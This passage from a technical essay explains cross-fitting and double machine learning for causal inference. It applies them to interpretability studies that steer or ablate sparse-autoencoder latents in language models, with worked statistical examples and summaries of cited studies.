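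Y_i = μ + θ(T_i − ½) + U_i

The expected treatment is ½, so the researcher needs to predict only the outcome. Suppose the predictor gives weight ½ to the outcome of the most similar unit in its training data and weight ½ to the average of many others, which is close to μ. If unit i is in the training data, the most similar unit is i itself. The prediction is then ½Y_i + ½μ, which leaves the residual

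Y_i − ℓ̂_i = ½(Y_i − μ) = ½θ(T_i − ½) + ½U_i

Regressing this on T_i − ½ gives θ/2. The predictor has explained away half of the treatment's effect along with half of the noise.

Now suppose the prediction for unit i comes from a model trained only on other units. The most similar unit is some other unit j, and the residual is

Y_i − ℓ̂_i = θ(T_i − ½) + U_i − ½(Y_j − μ)

Unit j's outcome is independent of unit i's coin flip, so the last term adds noise but no bias, and the regression gives θ.

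If the average outcome is 60 under treatment and 50 under control, then θ = 10. A treated unit with an outcome of 60 gets an in-sample prediction of 57.5, and a control unit with an outcome of 50 gets 52.5. Their residuals are 2.5 and −2.5, a difference of 5. Predictions fitted on other units average 55 for both groups, so the average residuals differ by 10. The in-sample analysis also halves the noise in the residuals, and therefore the reported standard error, so its confidence interval is too narrow and centred on the wrong value.

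More data doesn't reduce the bias if the weight on a unit's own outcome stays at ½. In general, a weight of w gives an estimate of (1 − w)θ. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a case in which w shrinks slightly more slowly than n^(-1/2). If w is n^(-0.4), for example, it is about 0.025 with 10,000 units and 0.004 with a million. Over that range, sampling error falls by a factor of ten but the bias falls by a factor of only about six, so the bias grows relative to the sampling error. This predictor would look excellent if judged only by its accuracy, because it converges almost as fast as an estimate from a simple, correctly specified model.

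### The K-fold procedure

Cross-fitting rotates the parts of the data so that every unit gets a prediction from models trained on other units:

1. Divide the units at random into K folds of about equal size.
2. For each fold, train m̂ and ℓ̂ on all the units outside it.
3. Use these two models to predict the treatment and the outcome for the units inside the fold, and subtract the predictions to obtain residuals.
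4. Pool the residuals from all K folds and calculate θ̂ with the residual-on-residual formula.
5. Calculate the standard error from the same residuals, as if the nuisance functions were known.

The squared standard error in step 5 is the mean of r_i²s_i², divided by n times the square of the mean of r_i², where r_i is the treatment residual and s_i is the outcome residual minus θ̂r_i. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two, probably because each nuisance model then trains on more data. They also describe estimating θ separately in each fold and averaging the results, but they generally prefer pooling because it is more stable. The random division into folds adds some variation, so repeating the analysis with different folds is a sensible check.

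A simulation by Ahrens and colleagues shows how much cross-fitting can matter in a realistic analysis. It uses instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the treatment. The researcher predicts the treatment from these instruments and estimates its effect using only the predicted variation. Each of the 1,000 simulated datasets had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, only six of which helped predict the treatment. The true effect was zero, and every estimator used an orthogonal score. With boosted trees, a common machine learning method, and no cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37 and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02 and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

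### When the whole sample can serve for both steps

Cross-fitting guards against predictors that follow individual outcomes too closely. Some predictors can't do this, and the traditional way to guarantee that they can't is a Donsker condition, which limits the complexity of the set of functions the predictor can come from. Such conditions suit smooth functions of a few variables, but Chernozhukov and colleagues show that they fail even for linear models if the number of variables grows with the sample size.

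Weaker limits on complexity can also suffice, but they tend to be restrictive. For example, instrumental-variable results using the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, require the square of the number of relevant instruments to be much smaller than the sample size when the data are not split. Splitting relaxes this requirement so that only the number itself must be much smaller than the sample size. For a sample of 10,000, the number of relevant instruments must be far below 100 without splitting, but only far below 10,000 with it.

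Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, show that researchers can reuse the whole sample if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing any one observation changes its predictions by an amount that shrinks faster than n^(-1/2). This condition restricts the algorithm instead of the set of possible functions. The score must still be orthogonal, and the nuisance errors must meet the n^(-1/4) condition.

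Chen and colleagues' main example is bagging, which trains many copies of a predictor on random subsamples and averages them. Bagging would also fix the predictor in the coin-flip experiment. With 10,000 units and subsamples of 50, each unit appears in only 0.5% of the subsamples. The weight that the nearest-unit part of the predictor puts on a unit's own outcome therefore falls from ½ to about 0.0025, and the estimate becomes about 0.9975θ. In general, the subsamples must be much smaller than the square root of the sample size. The stability requirement can't be relaxed much, as Chen and colleagues show with a counterexample in which the change is exactly of order n^(-1/2) and the argument fails.

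Reusing the sample is most attractive when data are scarce, because two-fold cross-fitting trains each model on only half the data. But many flexible learners have not been proven stable, and without such a proof, cross-fitting is the safer default.

### Unmeasured confounders and missing comparisons

Cross-fitting addresses estimation error, so it can't supply information that the data lack. Without randomisation, identifying the average effect of a binary treatment requires ignorability and positivity among units with the same X. Econometricians call these conditions unconfoundedness and overlap.

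Suppose an unmeasured confounder C is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let T = C + V and Y = θT + C + U, where V has variance 1 and is independent of C. In a large sample, regressing Y on T gives θ + ½, because the regression attributes half of C's effect to T. The same bias occurs in every fold, so cross-fitting does not remove it.

Text sometimes contains a confounder that is missing from the rest of the data. In *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) consider a study of whether vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Socioeconomic status may affect both, and medical records might mention it only in doctors' notes. If the notes carry no information about it, the effect is not identified and no estimator can recover it.

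The usual orthogonal estimator for a yes-or-no treatment makes the role of overlap visible. Let π(X) be the probability of treatment, and let μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) be the expected outcomes with and without it. The estimated effect is the average over all units of

μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + T(Y − μ₁(X))/π(X) − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − π(X))

The first two terms predict the effect, and the others correct the predictions using observed outcomes. A treated unit with π(X) = 0.01 receives a weight of 100 in the correction, so a few such units can dominate the result. If π(X) is zero, no fold contains treated units with that X, so μ₁(X) is an extrapolation.

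Double machine learning can reduce confounding bias and still produce confidence intervals that miss the true effect. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) took about 62,000 European Union laws and simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on the laws' subjects. The estimators used the texts but not the subjects. With latents from a sparse autoencoder as control variables, double machine learning reduced the bias from 0.286 to 0.132, against a true effect of 2, but none of its confidence intervals in 100 simulations contained the true effect.

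Matching, which compares treated laws only with untreated laws that have similar latent values, had a low bias of 0.034 but found matches for only 0.25% of the treated laws. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some combinations of subjects had too few treated and untreated laws for a reliable comparison. The outcome model also failed to converge, so poor overlap may not be the only cause. The low match rate made the shortage visible, while double machine learning returned a precise-looking estimate for the whole group.

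### Adjusting for the other properties of a text

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, apply cross-fitting to the problem Fong and Grimmer raised about a text's other properties. The treatment is military service in candidates' biographies. They have a language model write each biography, or repeat an existing one word for word, and record the model's internal representation R as it does so. In their analyses, R is the 4,096-entry activation at the last token in the last layer of Meta's open model Llama 3. They use R to adjust for the text's other properties and never edit R itself.

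Adjusting for all of R would destroy overlap. R determines the text, and the text determines whether it mentions military service, so the probability of treatment given R is always 0 or 1. Imai and Nakamura instead train a neural network to compress R into a deconfounder, f(R), which keeps the information that predicts readers' responses beyond the treatment itself. Their identification result rests on six assumptions:

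- Each person's response depends only on the text that person reads.
- The researchers assign prompts to people at random.
- The treatment feature is a fixed function of the text.
- The confounding features, meaning the other properties that affect responses, are also fixed functions of the text and have far fewer dimensions than it does.
- The treatment and confounding features are separable: the confounding features do not determine the treatment, and changing the treatment does not change them.
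- The language model decodes deterministically, so the same internal representation always produces the same text.

Separability is the hardest of the six assumptions to satisfy. The dishonourable discharge example violates it, as it violated Fong and Grimmer's requirement. If all six hold, there is a function f(R) that preserves overlap and is sufficient for adjustment.

To estimate the effect, Imai and Nakamura divide the data into K folds. For each fold, they use one part of the remaining data to learn f and the expected responses, and another part to learn the probability of treatment given f(R). They then apply the orthogonal formula for a yes-or-no treatment to the data in the fold, with f(R) in place of X. Many earlier methods trained the representation to predict the treatment as well as the response, which pushes the estimated probabilities of treatment towards 0 and 1.

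Their main simulations used 4,000 generated biographies with artificial responses. In the separable case, the treatment was a mention of the military, and the confounders were a topic combining politics and education and the text's positive or negative tone. In the other case, the treatment and one confounder were overlapping topics that shared words such as "college", "elected" and "senator". The true effect was between 10 and 20 throughout. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained it:

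| Features and strength of confounding | Bias without adjustment | Bias with adjustment | Coverage with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, weak | 3.61 | −0.33 | 94% |
| Separable, moderate | 7.95 | −1.07 | 95% |
| Separable, strong | 86.0 | −14.6 | 88% |
| Not separable, weak | 2.20 | 3.23 | 0% |
| Not separable, moderate | 4.39 | 6.70 | 0% |
| Not separable, strong | 44.0 | 76.3 | 0% |

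The method does well if the features are separable and confounding is weak or moderate. Under strong confounding, it removes most of the bias, but the remaining bias is about as large as the effect, and the average confidence interval is 113 points wide. If the features are not separable, the adjusted estimate is worse than a simple difference in means. Many estimated treatment probabilities in those simulations were close to zero, so researchers can treat such values as a warning sign.

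Imai and Nakamura also reanalysed 5,291 ratings of real candidates' biographies. With two-fold cross-fitting, they estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Double machine learning with representations from BERT, an older language model, gave an implausible estimate of 45.7 points. All of its estimated treatment probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

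### Learning a control or discovering the treatment

In all these applications, the researcher chooses the treatment before training any model, and the data determine only the adjustment. Imai and Nakamura use keywords such as "veteran" to decide which biographies mention military service, so they have a codebook function from the start. Ahrens and colleagues emphasise that double machine learning is useful only after the researcher has defined the target and understands the assumptions that link it to the data.

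This is why the estimated nuisance functions can differ between folds without much harm. Each fold's models approximate the same m and ℓ, and orthogonality limits how much their errors affect the estimate. Zhong and colleagues, for example, ran a simulation with newsgroup posts about computers, religion and other subjects. In the ten runs they show in detail, their procedure selected between 22 and 109 of 128 latents as controls. Yet over all 100 runs, the double machine learning estimates of the same effect had an average bias and a root-mean-square error of about 0.058 each, so they were consistently a little off but barely varied.

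Disagreement has a different meaning when the latents are candidate treatments. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) search for the feature of a text with the largest effect on an outcome, such as the feature of a course description that most increases enrolment. They contrast this with Imai and Nakamura's approach, in which the user names the feature. If one search selects formal style and another selects concrete examples, the resulting studies are about different treatments, and neither feature approximates the other. Orthogonality does not protect against this because it assumes a fixed target.

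When researchers estimate a nuisance function, splitting the data keeps each unit's own noise out of the prediction for that unit. They can rotate the folds because the effect they are estimating stays the same. When they discover the treatment from the data, the split also determines which effect the study will estimate, as in the single split used by Egami and colleagues.

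## What carries over when the treatment is an edit to a model's activations?

Researchers who edit activations have more control than those who study people or documents, because they choose the edit and can run the same prompt with and without it. This makes most of double machine learning unnecessary. They still need to split the data, because they have to find the feature before they can edit it.

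The table compares an experiment on activations with one in which people read candidates' biographies and rate the candidates:

| Element | Experiment on text | Experiment on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person | A prompt |
| Treatment | A property of the biography, such as military service | An edit Δ to the activations |
| Outcome | The person's rating | The model's output, such as the log-probability of a refusal |
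| Codebook | The rule that codes biographies for the property | The rule that turns activations into a feature and an edit, including the dictionary, latent, label and strength |
| Assignment | Random, with one biography per person | The experimenter runs every prompt both ways |
| Source of randomness | Which people take part and what each one reads | Which prompts are in the sample and, if the model samples its answers, decoding |

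If the model answers in free text, the study needs a second codebook function to score the answers, such as a classifier that labels each one as a refusal or not.

### Both outcomes for every prompt

Nobody can observe both of a person's potential outcomes, but researchers can observe both for a prompt. As Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out, a network has no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. For a prompt with activation H_i, a researcher can compute the individual effect

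D_i = F(H_i + Δ(H_i)) − F(H_i)

and estimate τ(Δ) by averaging D_i over n test prompts. The standard error is the standard deviation of the D_i divided by √n.

The assumptions behind a randomised experiment hold here by design. Each prompt runs separately, so editing one can't affect another's output. Every prompt receives both conditions, so ignorability and positivity hold. The researcher therefore doesn't need to estimate the nuisance functions, which are the probability of treatment and the expected outcome. Neyman orthogonality and the n^(-1/4) rate condition are unnecessary because they only serve to limit the effect of errors in those estimates.

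Running each prompt with and without the edit also gives a more precise estimate than editing only half the prompts. Suppose the outcome has variance σ² in both conditions and a prompt's two outcomes have a correlation of 0.8. If the researcher edits half of the n prompts and leaves the rest alone, the difference in means has variance 4σ²/n. If every prompt runs both ways, the variance is 2(1 − 0.8)σ²/n, or 0.4σ²/n, a tenth as large. Setting aside half the prompts for discovery doubles this to 0.8σ²/n, which is still well below 4σ²/n, so a split is more practical here than in a survey.

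Some evaluators don't run every intervention on every prompt. Asiaee describes adaptive tests that sample more often from interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, then weight each result by the intervention's probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the adaptive one. The evaluator knows both probabilities, so the weights still don't have to be estimated. If half of the draws come from the original plan, no weight exceeds 2.

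Sampling answers adds decoding noise to the measured effect of an edit. *Many Are My Names* accepts a steering effect only if it appears both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens according to their probabilities. The effect can differ greatly between the two settings. Suppose a model always opens its answer by either refusing or complying, and an edit raises the probability of refusing from 45% to 55%. At temperature 0, the model switches from complying to refusing. At temperature 1, the refusal rate rises by only 10 percentage points, and comparing one answer without the edit to one with it has a 20% chance of showing a change in the opposite direction. Generating more answers per prompt reduces this noise, but reducing the error from sampling prompts requires more prompts.

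The standard error above assumes that Δ was fixed in advance. If a researcher chose the latent, layer or strength by looking at the same prompts, the choice may reflect those prompts' peculiarities. So researchers still need to split the data for the reason Egami and colleagues gave, which is to fix the measure before estimating its effect. Double machine learning splits the data to keep a unit's outcome out of its own nuisance predictions, and that reason no longer applies.

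### When nuisance functions return

Researchers need nuisance functions again when they use natural variation in a feature instead of an edit. Suppose a researcher compares refusal rates in a deployed model's recorded conversations when a latent was active and when it was inactive. Harmful requests may both activate the latent and cause refusals, so the researcher must predict the latent's activation and the refusal from other properties of the prompt. The prompt determines whether the latent is active, so the researcher also needs something like Imai and Nakamura's deconfounder to preserve overlap.

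They also return when latents serve as control variables for a treatment outside the model, as in Zhong and colleagues' study. In one of their simulations with newsgroup posts, whether a post was about computers affected both treatment and outcome, and the true effect was 2. Without adjustment, the bias was 0.153. Double machine learning reduced the bias to 0.048 when the controls were latents, but raised it to 0.187 when they were the dense text embeddings from which the latents came. The choice of representation matters in this way because the researchers can't assign the treatment.

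When edited runs take a lot of compute, a researcher could predict the effect of an edit on every prompt, then correct the average prediction using edited runs on a random subset. Modarressi and colleagues similarly correct a model's scores with human ones. The predictor must not be fitted to the outcomes used to correct it, which cross-fitting can ensure. Guo and colleagues cross-fit in this sense when they predict the effect of ablating a latent from the ordinary association between its activation and the output.

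### Does a learned edit violate SUTVA?

A common way to find a steering direction is to subtract the mean activation on one group of prompts from the mean on another:

v = mean of h over n refused prompts − mean of h over n answered prompts

If we replace one refused prompt that has activation h with another that has activation h′, v changes by (h′ − h)/n, so every prompt in the study receives a slightly different edit. This resembles the analyst-induced SUTVA violation, in which one person's measured outcome depends on what happened to others. Egami and colleagues define that violation for texts and do not discuss activations, so applying it to edits extends their argument.

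Whether steering violates the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) depends on how we define the treatment. If the treatment is "steering along the refusal direction", then the outcome for prompt i is F(h_i + εv_J), where v_J is the direction found using the set of discovery prompts J. This outcome depends on prompts other than i, which violates SUTVA. The treatment also has hidden versions, because a different discovery sample would produce a different edit with the same name.

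If the treatment is the vector εv itself, there is no violation, because once the researcher has computed v, the effect on prompt i depends only on prompt i. τ(εv) also has a definite value wherever v came from. The remaining problem is selection bias. The discovery prompts helped determine v, so the edit's average effect on them may differ from its average effect in the population.

A one-dimensional example shows the bias. Suppose activations are +1 or −1 with equal probability and the output is F(h) = h². The researcher computes v as the mean of n discovery activations, taking the other group's mean to be zero, and adds v to each activation. This changes the output by

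(h + v)² − h² = 2hv + v²

On fresh prompts, h averages zero, so the average effect is v². On the discovery prompts, h averages exactly v, so the measured effect is 3v², three times the true effect. The expected value of v² is 1/n, so with 100 discovery prompts the measured effect averages 0.03 and the true effect 0.01. The bias arises because the effect of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. If F were linear, the edit would change every output by the same amount, and reusing the discovery prompts would not bias the estimate.

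The selection-bias account is better for a study that reports its vector, because the estimand then exists. It also fits the formal definition, which compares the codebooks that would result from two different random assignments. If every prompt runs both with and without the edit, only one assignment is possible, so the assumption that the codebook would be the same under every assignment is trivially true, though it is hard to justify in a survey. A researcher can still violate it literally by editing a random half of the prompts, reading the answers and inventing outcome categories from them, which would reproduce the problem in the four-person experiment.

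The SUTVA account is more useful when a study reports only a label. The claim that "steering along the refusal direction raises refusals by 20 points" doesn't specify which vector produced the increase, and another team following the same recipe would test a different one. However the treatment is defined, the researcher should learn v on the discovery split and measure its effect on the test split. The definition matters more if the researcher wants to rotate the splits.

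### What does an average over folds describe?

Suppose a researcher cross-fits with five folds, each time searching for a refusal feature on four folds and measuring its effect on the fifth. In four of the rounds, the search selects the same latent, which raises the refusal rate by 10 points. In the other round, it selects a different latent, which lowers the rate by 5 points. The average effect is an increase of 7 points, but neither latent has that effect.

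Hubbard, Kherad-Pajouh and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical Inference for Data Adaptive Target Parameters*, accept the average as the estimand. They call it a data-adaptive target parameter because the data help to define it. If Δ_k is the edit found without fold k, the target is

(1/K) Σ τ(Δ_k)

and the estimate is the average of the K held-out estimates. With folds of equal size, its squared standard error is the average of the folds' outcome variances, divided by the total number of prompts. The search can be as complicated as the researcher likes, and nobody needs to write it down beforehand, but the choice of Δ_k must not use fold k. An automated search can meet this condition, while a person who has already read all the prompts can't.

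Hubbard and colleagues' theorem requires the distribution of individual effects under each selected edit to converge as the sample grows. This condition may fail if two latents with different effects are tied for first, because the search could keep switching between them. Even when the theorem applies, Hubbard and colleagues note that an average over splits may be harder to interpret than a single parameter.

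The van der Laan Lab's *Using a data-adaptive target parameter and CV-TMLE in survival analysis* (2020) answers students' questions about searching for the occupations with the highest risk of leukaemia. Different training samples may select different occupations, so the study can draw conclusions only about the average effect across the selected occupations. Rejecting the hypothesis that this average is zero implies that at least one of those occupations has an effect, but doesn't identify which one. If the selection is stable, the average can be interpreted in the usual way.

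The alternative in the reply is to estimate every candidate's effect and correct for the number of candidates. That would be practical for the 52 latents that O'Brien and colleagues compared, but a simple Bonferroni correction across all 24,576 latents in their dictionary would require a p-value below about two in a million.

The average effect is exactly the expected effect of choosing one of the K edits at random and applying it. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) gives the corresponding interpretation for predictive models, where the average error over folds is the error of a model that picks one of the fitted predictions at random. The average effect generally differs from the effect of the average edit, though the two are equal for fixed steering vectors if the output is linear.

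Rotating folds gives results that are easier to interpret when the candidates share a common scale. *Discovery of critical thresholds in mixed exposures* uses data-adaptive parameters to find regions of exposure with especially high or low average outcomes, and repeats the search in each fold. The thresholds refer to the same measured exposures in every fold, so a reader can see how much the regions differ. Activation directions learned separately in two folds have no such common scale.

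### How many latents recur?

If each fold trained its own sparse autoencoder, the researcher would have to match latents between dictionaries, which is difficult even when the dictionaries come from identical data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired each latent with one in the other dictionary to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

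Later figures are often higher. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions was at least 0.7 for some latent there. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match rate for the reasoning model ORZ-7B, but each dictionary had just 15 latents.

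| Source | Model | Latents | Average share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |

The models, layers and matching rules also differ, so dictionary size is not the only possible explanation for this pattern. But Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when they enlarged only the dictionary. In their review, Barez and colleagues conclude that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the seed changes, and they recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error. *Position* (2025) proposes a standard measure of stability, the average similarity of matched features in two dictionaries.

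*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between two runs with different seeds and data orders. It compares features with the same index number in both runs. Independently initialised dictionaries have no common order, so the two runs probably started from the same dictionary. If so, the result is weak evidence that separate searches would find the same features.

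The type of autoencoder also matters. In the GPT-2 experiments, fewer than 1% of latents almost never recurred in standard autoencoders, which penalise the total activation of their latents. But these autoencoders explained 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the main type still almost never recurred after 10 billion tokens.

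Stable latents, those that recur, are more likely to matter. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents from the reconstructed activations and measured the model's errors in predicting the next token. Removing stable latents increased these errors much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely those are active. Still, an unstable latent can be easy to interpret, and it might matter for one narrow behaviour even if it contributes little overall.

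Matching two latents doesn't guarantee that they have the same causal effect. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If d and d′ are matched directions of length one, then

d′ = 0.7d + 0.71u

where u is perpendicular to d. If the output responds only to movement along u, steering along d does nothing, but steering along d′ has 71% of the effect of steering along u itself. A researcher who averages effects over matched latents should therefore check that the effects agree as well as the directions.

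Another possibility is to match whole subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents together span similar subspaces in different runs. Two folds might therefore give similar estimates of the effect of removing the subspace, even if they yield different individual directions. However, the unstable latents' subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, so removing all of it would be a drastic edit. The approach is more promising for a small group of related latents.

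*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a suggestive result from networks trained to solve physics equations. Matched directions from different autoencoder seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35, while a measure of where causal effects were concentrated remained stable across seeds of the physics network. Because the stability result didn't compare autoencoder seeds, it doesn't show that two autoencoders trained on the same network would lead to the same causal conclusion.

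### Rotating only the selection

The simplest way to keep features comparable across folds is to train one dictionary, freeze it and repeat only the selection of latents. Latent 22373 then refers to the same direction in every fold, so the researcher can count how often the search selects it. The conclusions still depend on that dictionary, because training with another seed might not have produced the latent.

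Guo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They divided up to 200 prompts per task into five folds, selected up to ten latents using four folds and ablated them together on the fifth. They repeated this for several selection rules, including correlation with the output and estimated intervention effects. The chosen latents can differ from fold to fold, but the average over folds still has a clear meaning because the experiment compares which rule chooses latents with larger effects.

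The researchers averaged the absolute size of each fold's mean effect. This kept opposite effects from canceling, but noise alone would give even a useless set of latents a positive score. They also calculated confidence intervals with the selected sets held fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation that would come from selecting latents on different prompts.

A study of one feature can use a single split instead of rotation. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) selects the feature with the largest mean activation difference over 1,400 discovery pairs and reserves 350 other prompts for each model. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses separate development, selection and test splits, with 1,616 of its 2,116 items in the test split. The researchers fixed the estimator before reading any test results. A single split gives less precise estimates than rotation, but each estimate describes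 only one feature.

A discovered feature may also be impossible to test on the other split. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) accepts features on one split and tests the effects of ablating them on another. For 191 features, the relevant concept occurred too rarely in the second split to test, and for 141 of those it never occurred. A single word fragment, the "send" in "Townsend", accounted for 118 of the 191. It occurred 140 times in the first split, always in the same article. This is a practical version of the positivity problem, because the experimenter can edit any prompt but can't ablate a concept's natural activation where the concept never occurs.

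### Different splits, different results

Splitting the same data differently at random can change the conclusion, even with the same method. In *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2024) reanalysed data on 390 parliamentary candidates in Sierra Leone. A lasso regression chose which of 48 characteristics to use in predicting party officials' support for each candidate, and ten-fold cross-validation set how strict the selection was. Across many random splits, the two most common results were a model with 14 characteristics and a model with none, each occurring more than 20% of the time.

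Evaluations of sparse autoencoders have similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same tests five times on one dictionary, changing only the evaluation's random seed. One test ablates the latents that most damage a classifier for a chosen concept and checks whether classifiers for other concepts are damaged less. With 50 latents ablated, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. Two single-run scores would have to differ by about 0.083, almost as much as the average score, for the difference to be reliable. In a separate comparison of four dictionary designs, a different design scored best under each of three training seeds on several tests.

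Researchers can repeat the split and combine the results. *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020) repeats its cross-fitting procedure over 100 random divisions. Ritzwoller and Romano let the researcher choose a tolerance, such as 1 percentage point, and an error rate, such as 5%. Their procedure then adds splits until two independent runs on the same data would differ by more than the tolerance only about 5% of the time. Repeating the split reduces variation from the random division, but not the uncertainty from a limited sample of prompts.

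Confidence intervals for such averages must account for the same prompts appearing in many splits. Fava proves that averages over repeated cross-fitting are approximately normal in large samples, even with very complex models, if the fitted models converge to some limit. The usual intervals can still be too narrow when comparing two models, so he derives a different method for that case. They could also be too narrow when comparing two rules for selecting latents.

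Taking the median across splits makes the result less sensitive to an unusual split. Fava describes a proposal by Chernozhukov and coauthors to take medians of the estimates, confidence limits and p-values. Suppose five splits give effects of 12, 11, 13, 12 and −30 points. The mean is 3.6 and the median is 12. The median describes most of the splits better, but it doesn't show that one split gave a very different effect.

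A median p-value also needs a stricter threshold. If all the split-specific effects are zero, each p-value has at most a 2.5% chance of being below 0.025, so on average at most 2.5% of them are. The chance that at least half are below 0.025 can't exceed 5%, or the average share would be greater than 2.5%. Requiring a median below 0.025 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, however strongly the splits depend on one another.

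None of these methods chooses a single feature to study. The original researchers in Sierra Leone addressed this by keeping characteristics that the lasso had selected in more than 200 of 400 random divisions. Interpretability researchers could do the same with the latents of a frozen dictionary. But across the divisions every prompt would influence the choice, so measuring the chosen latent's effect without selection bias would require a separate set of prompts that was never used in the divisions.

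## How much overfitting does a held-out set remove?

A fresh set of prompts removes the bias from picking the best-looking latent, and for a simple search we can calculate the size of that bias. Researchers who test several latents on the fresh prompts still need to correct for the number of tests, and the protection weakens each time they reuse those prompts.

### The best of 16,384 inert latents

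Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, and ablating any one of them has no average effect on the output. A researcher measures every latent's effect on the same 100 prompts. Each latent's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, so its estimated average has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. If the errors are roughly normal and independent across latents, the largest estimate will be about 0.40, or four standard errors above zero. Without correction for the number of latents tested, that estimate has a p-value of about 0.00006 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.60. On 100 fresh prompts, the same latent's estimate will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2, because its true average effect is zero.

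For m inert latents, n prompts and a per-prompt standard deviation of σ, the expected value of the largest estimate is at most

σ√(2 ln m / n)

which is 0.44 here. To see why, let M be the largest estimate and let s = σ/√n. For any positive t, e^(tM) can't exceed the sum of e^(t × estimate) over all m latents, and each term in that sum has mean e^(t²s²/2). It follows that E[M] ≤ (ln m)/t + ts²/2, and choosing t = √(2 ln m)/s gives the bound. The bias therefore depends only weakly on the size of the dictionary. Doubling the number of latents raises the bound from 0.44 to 0.46, while using four times as many prompts halves it. Even a search over 20 inert latents would produce a winner with an average estimate of 0.19.

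The bias is smaller if the latents share noise. Suppose the errors of any two latents have correlation ρ. We can write each error as a part common to all latents plus a part specific to that latent. The common part averages zero and doesn't affect which latent has the highest estimate, so the expected value of that estimate falls to 0.40 × √(1 − ρ), or 0.20 if ρ is 0.75. However, shared noise could also make many latents look effective at once. If a few of the 100 prompts happen to react strongly to almost any edit, hundreds of inert latents could have high estimates, and their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

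In practice, some latents do have effects, so only part of the largest estimate is luck. If true effects vary across latents with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the standard error, the largest estimate is about 0.56 and on average half of it is real. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a correction that pulls every estimate towards the average of all the candidates, and pulls harder when the estimates are noisy. The correction needs no split, but it suits candidates whose true effects come from a common distribution. If a few strong latents sit among thousands of inert ones, it could shrink the strong ones too much.

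Selection distorts results least when one candidate is clearly the best. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports simulations in which an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the winning candidate contained its true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had any signal. Coverage rose to 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one.

### Twenty latents on the test split

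Now suppose the researcher tests the 20 best latents on fresh prompts, each at the 5% level. If all 20 are inert, we should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false positive on average. Each test is valid, but splitting the data doesn't correct for the number of tests. Studies can test many more than 20 latents. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, between 605 and 1,453 features in each setting passed a screening threshold, and the researchers tested 150. At the 5% level, 150 inert features would produce 7.5 false positives on average.

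The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 latents needs a p-value below 0.0025. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated. The researcher can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, usually with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and accepts the first k latents. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1, Bonferroni accepts one latent and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four. However, Benjamini-Hochberg allows about one in 20 accepted latents to be false on average, and it guarantees this limit only if the tests are independent or suitably positively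 dependent.

A correction for multiple testing covers only the hypotheses being tested. Guo and colleagues use Benjamini-Hochberg to select candidate latents for each task from observed activations. They point out that this controls selection errors but does not test the effect of an intervention.

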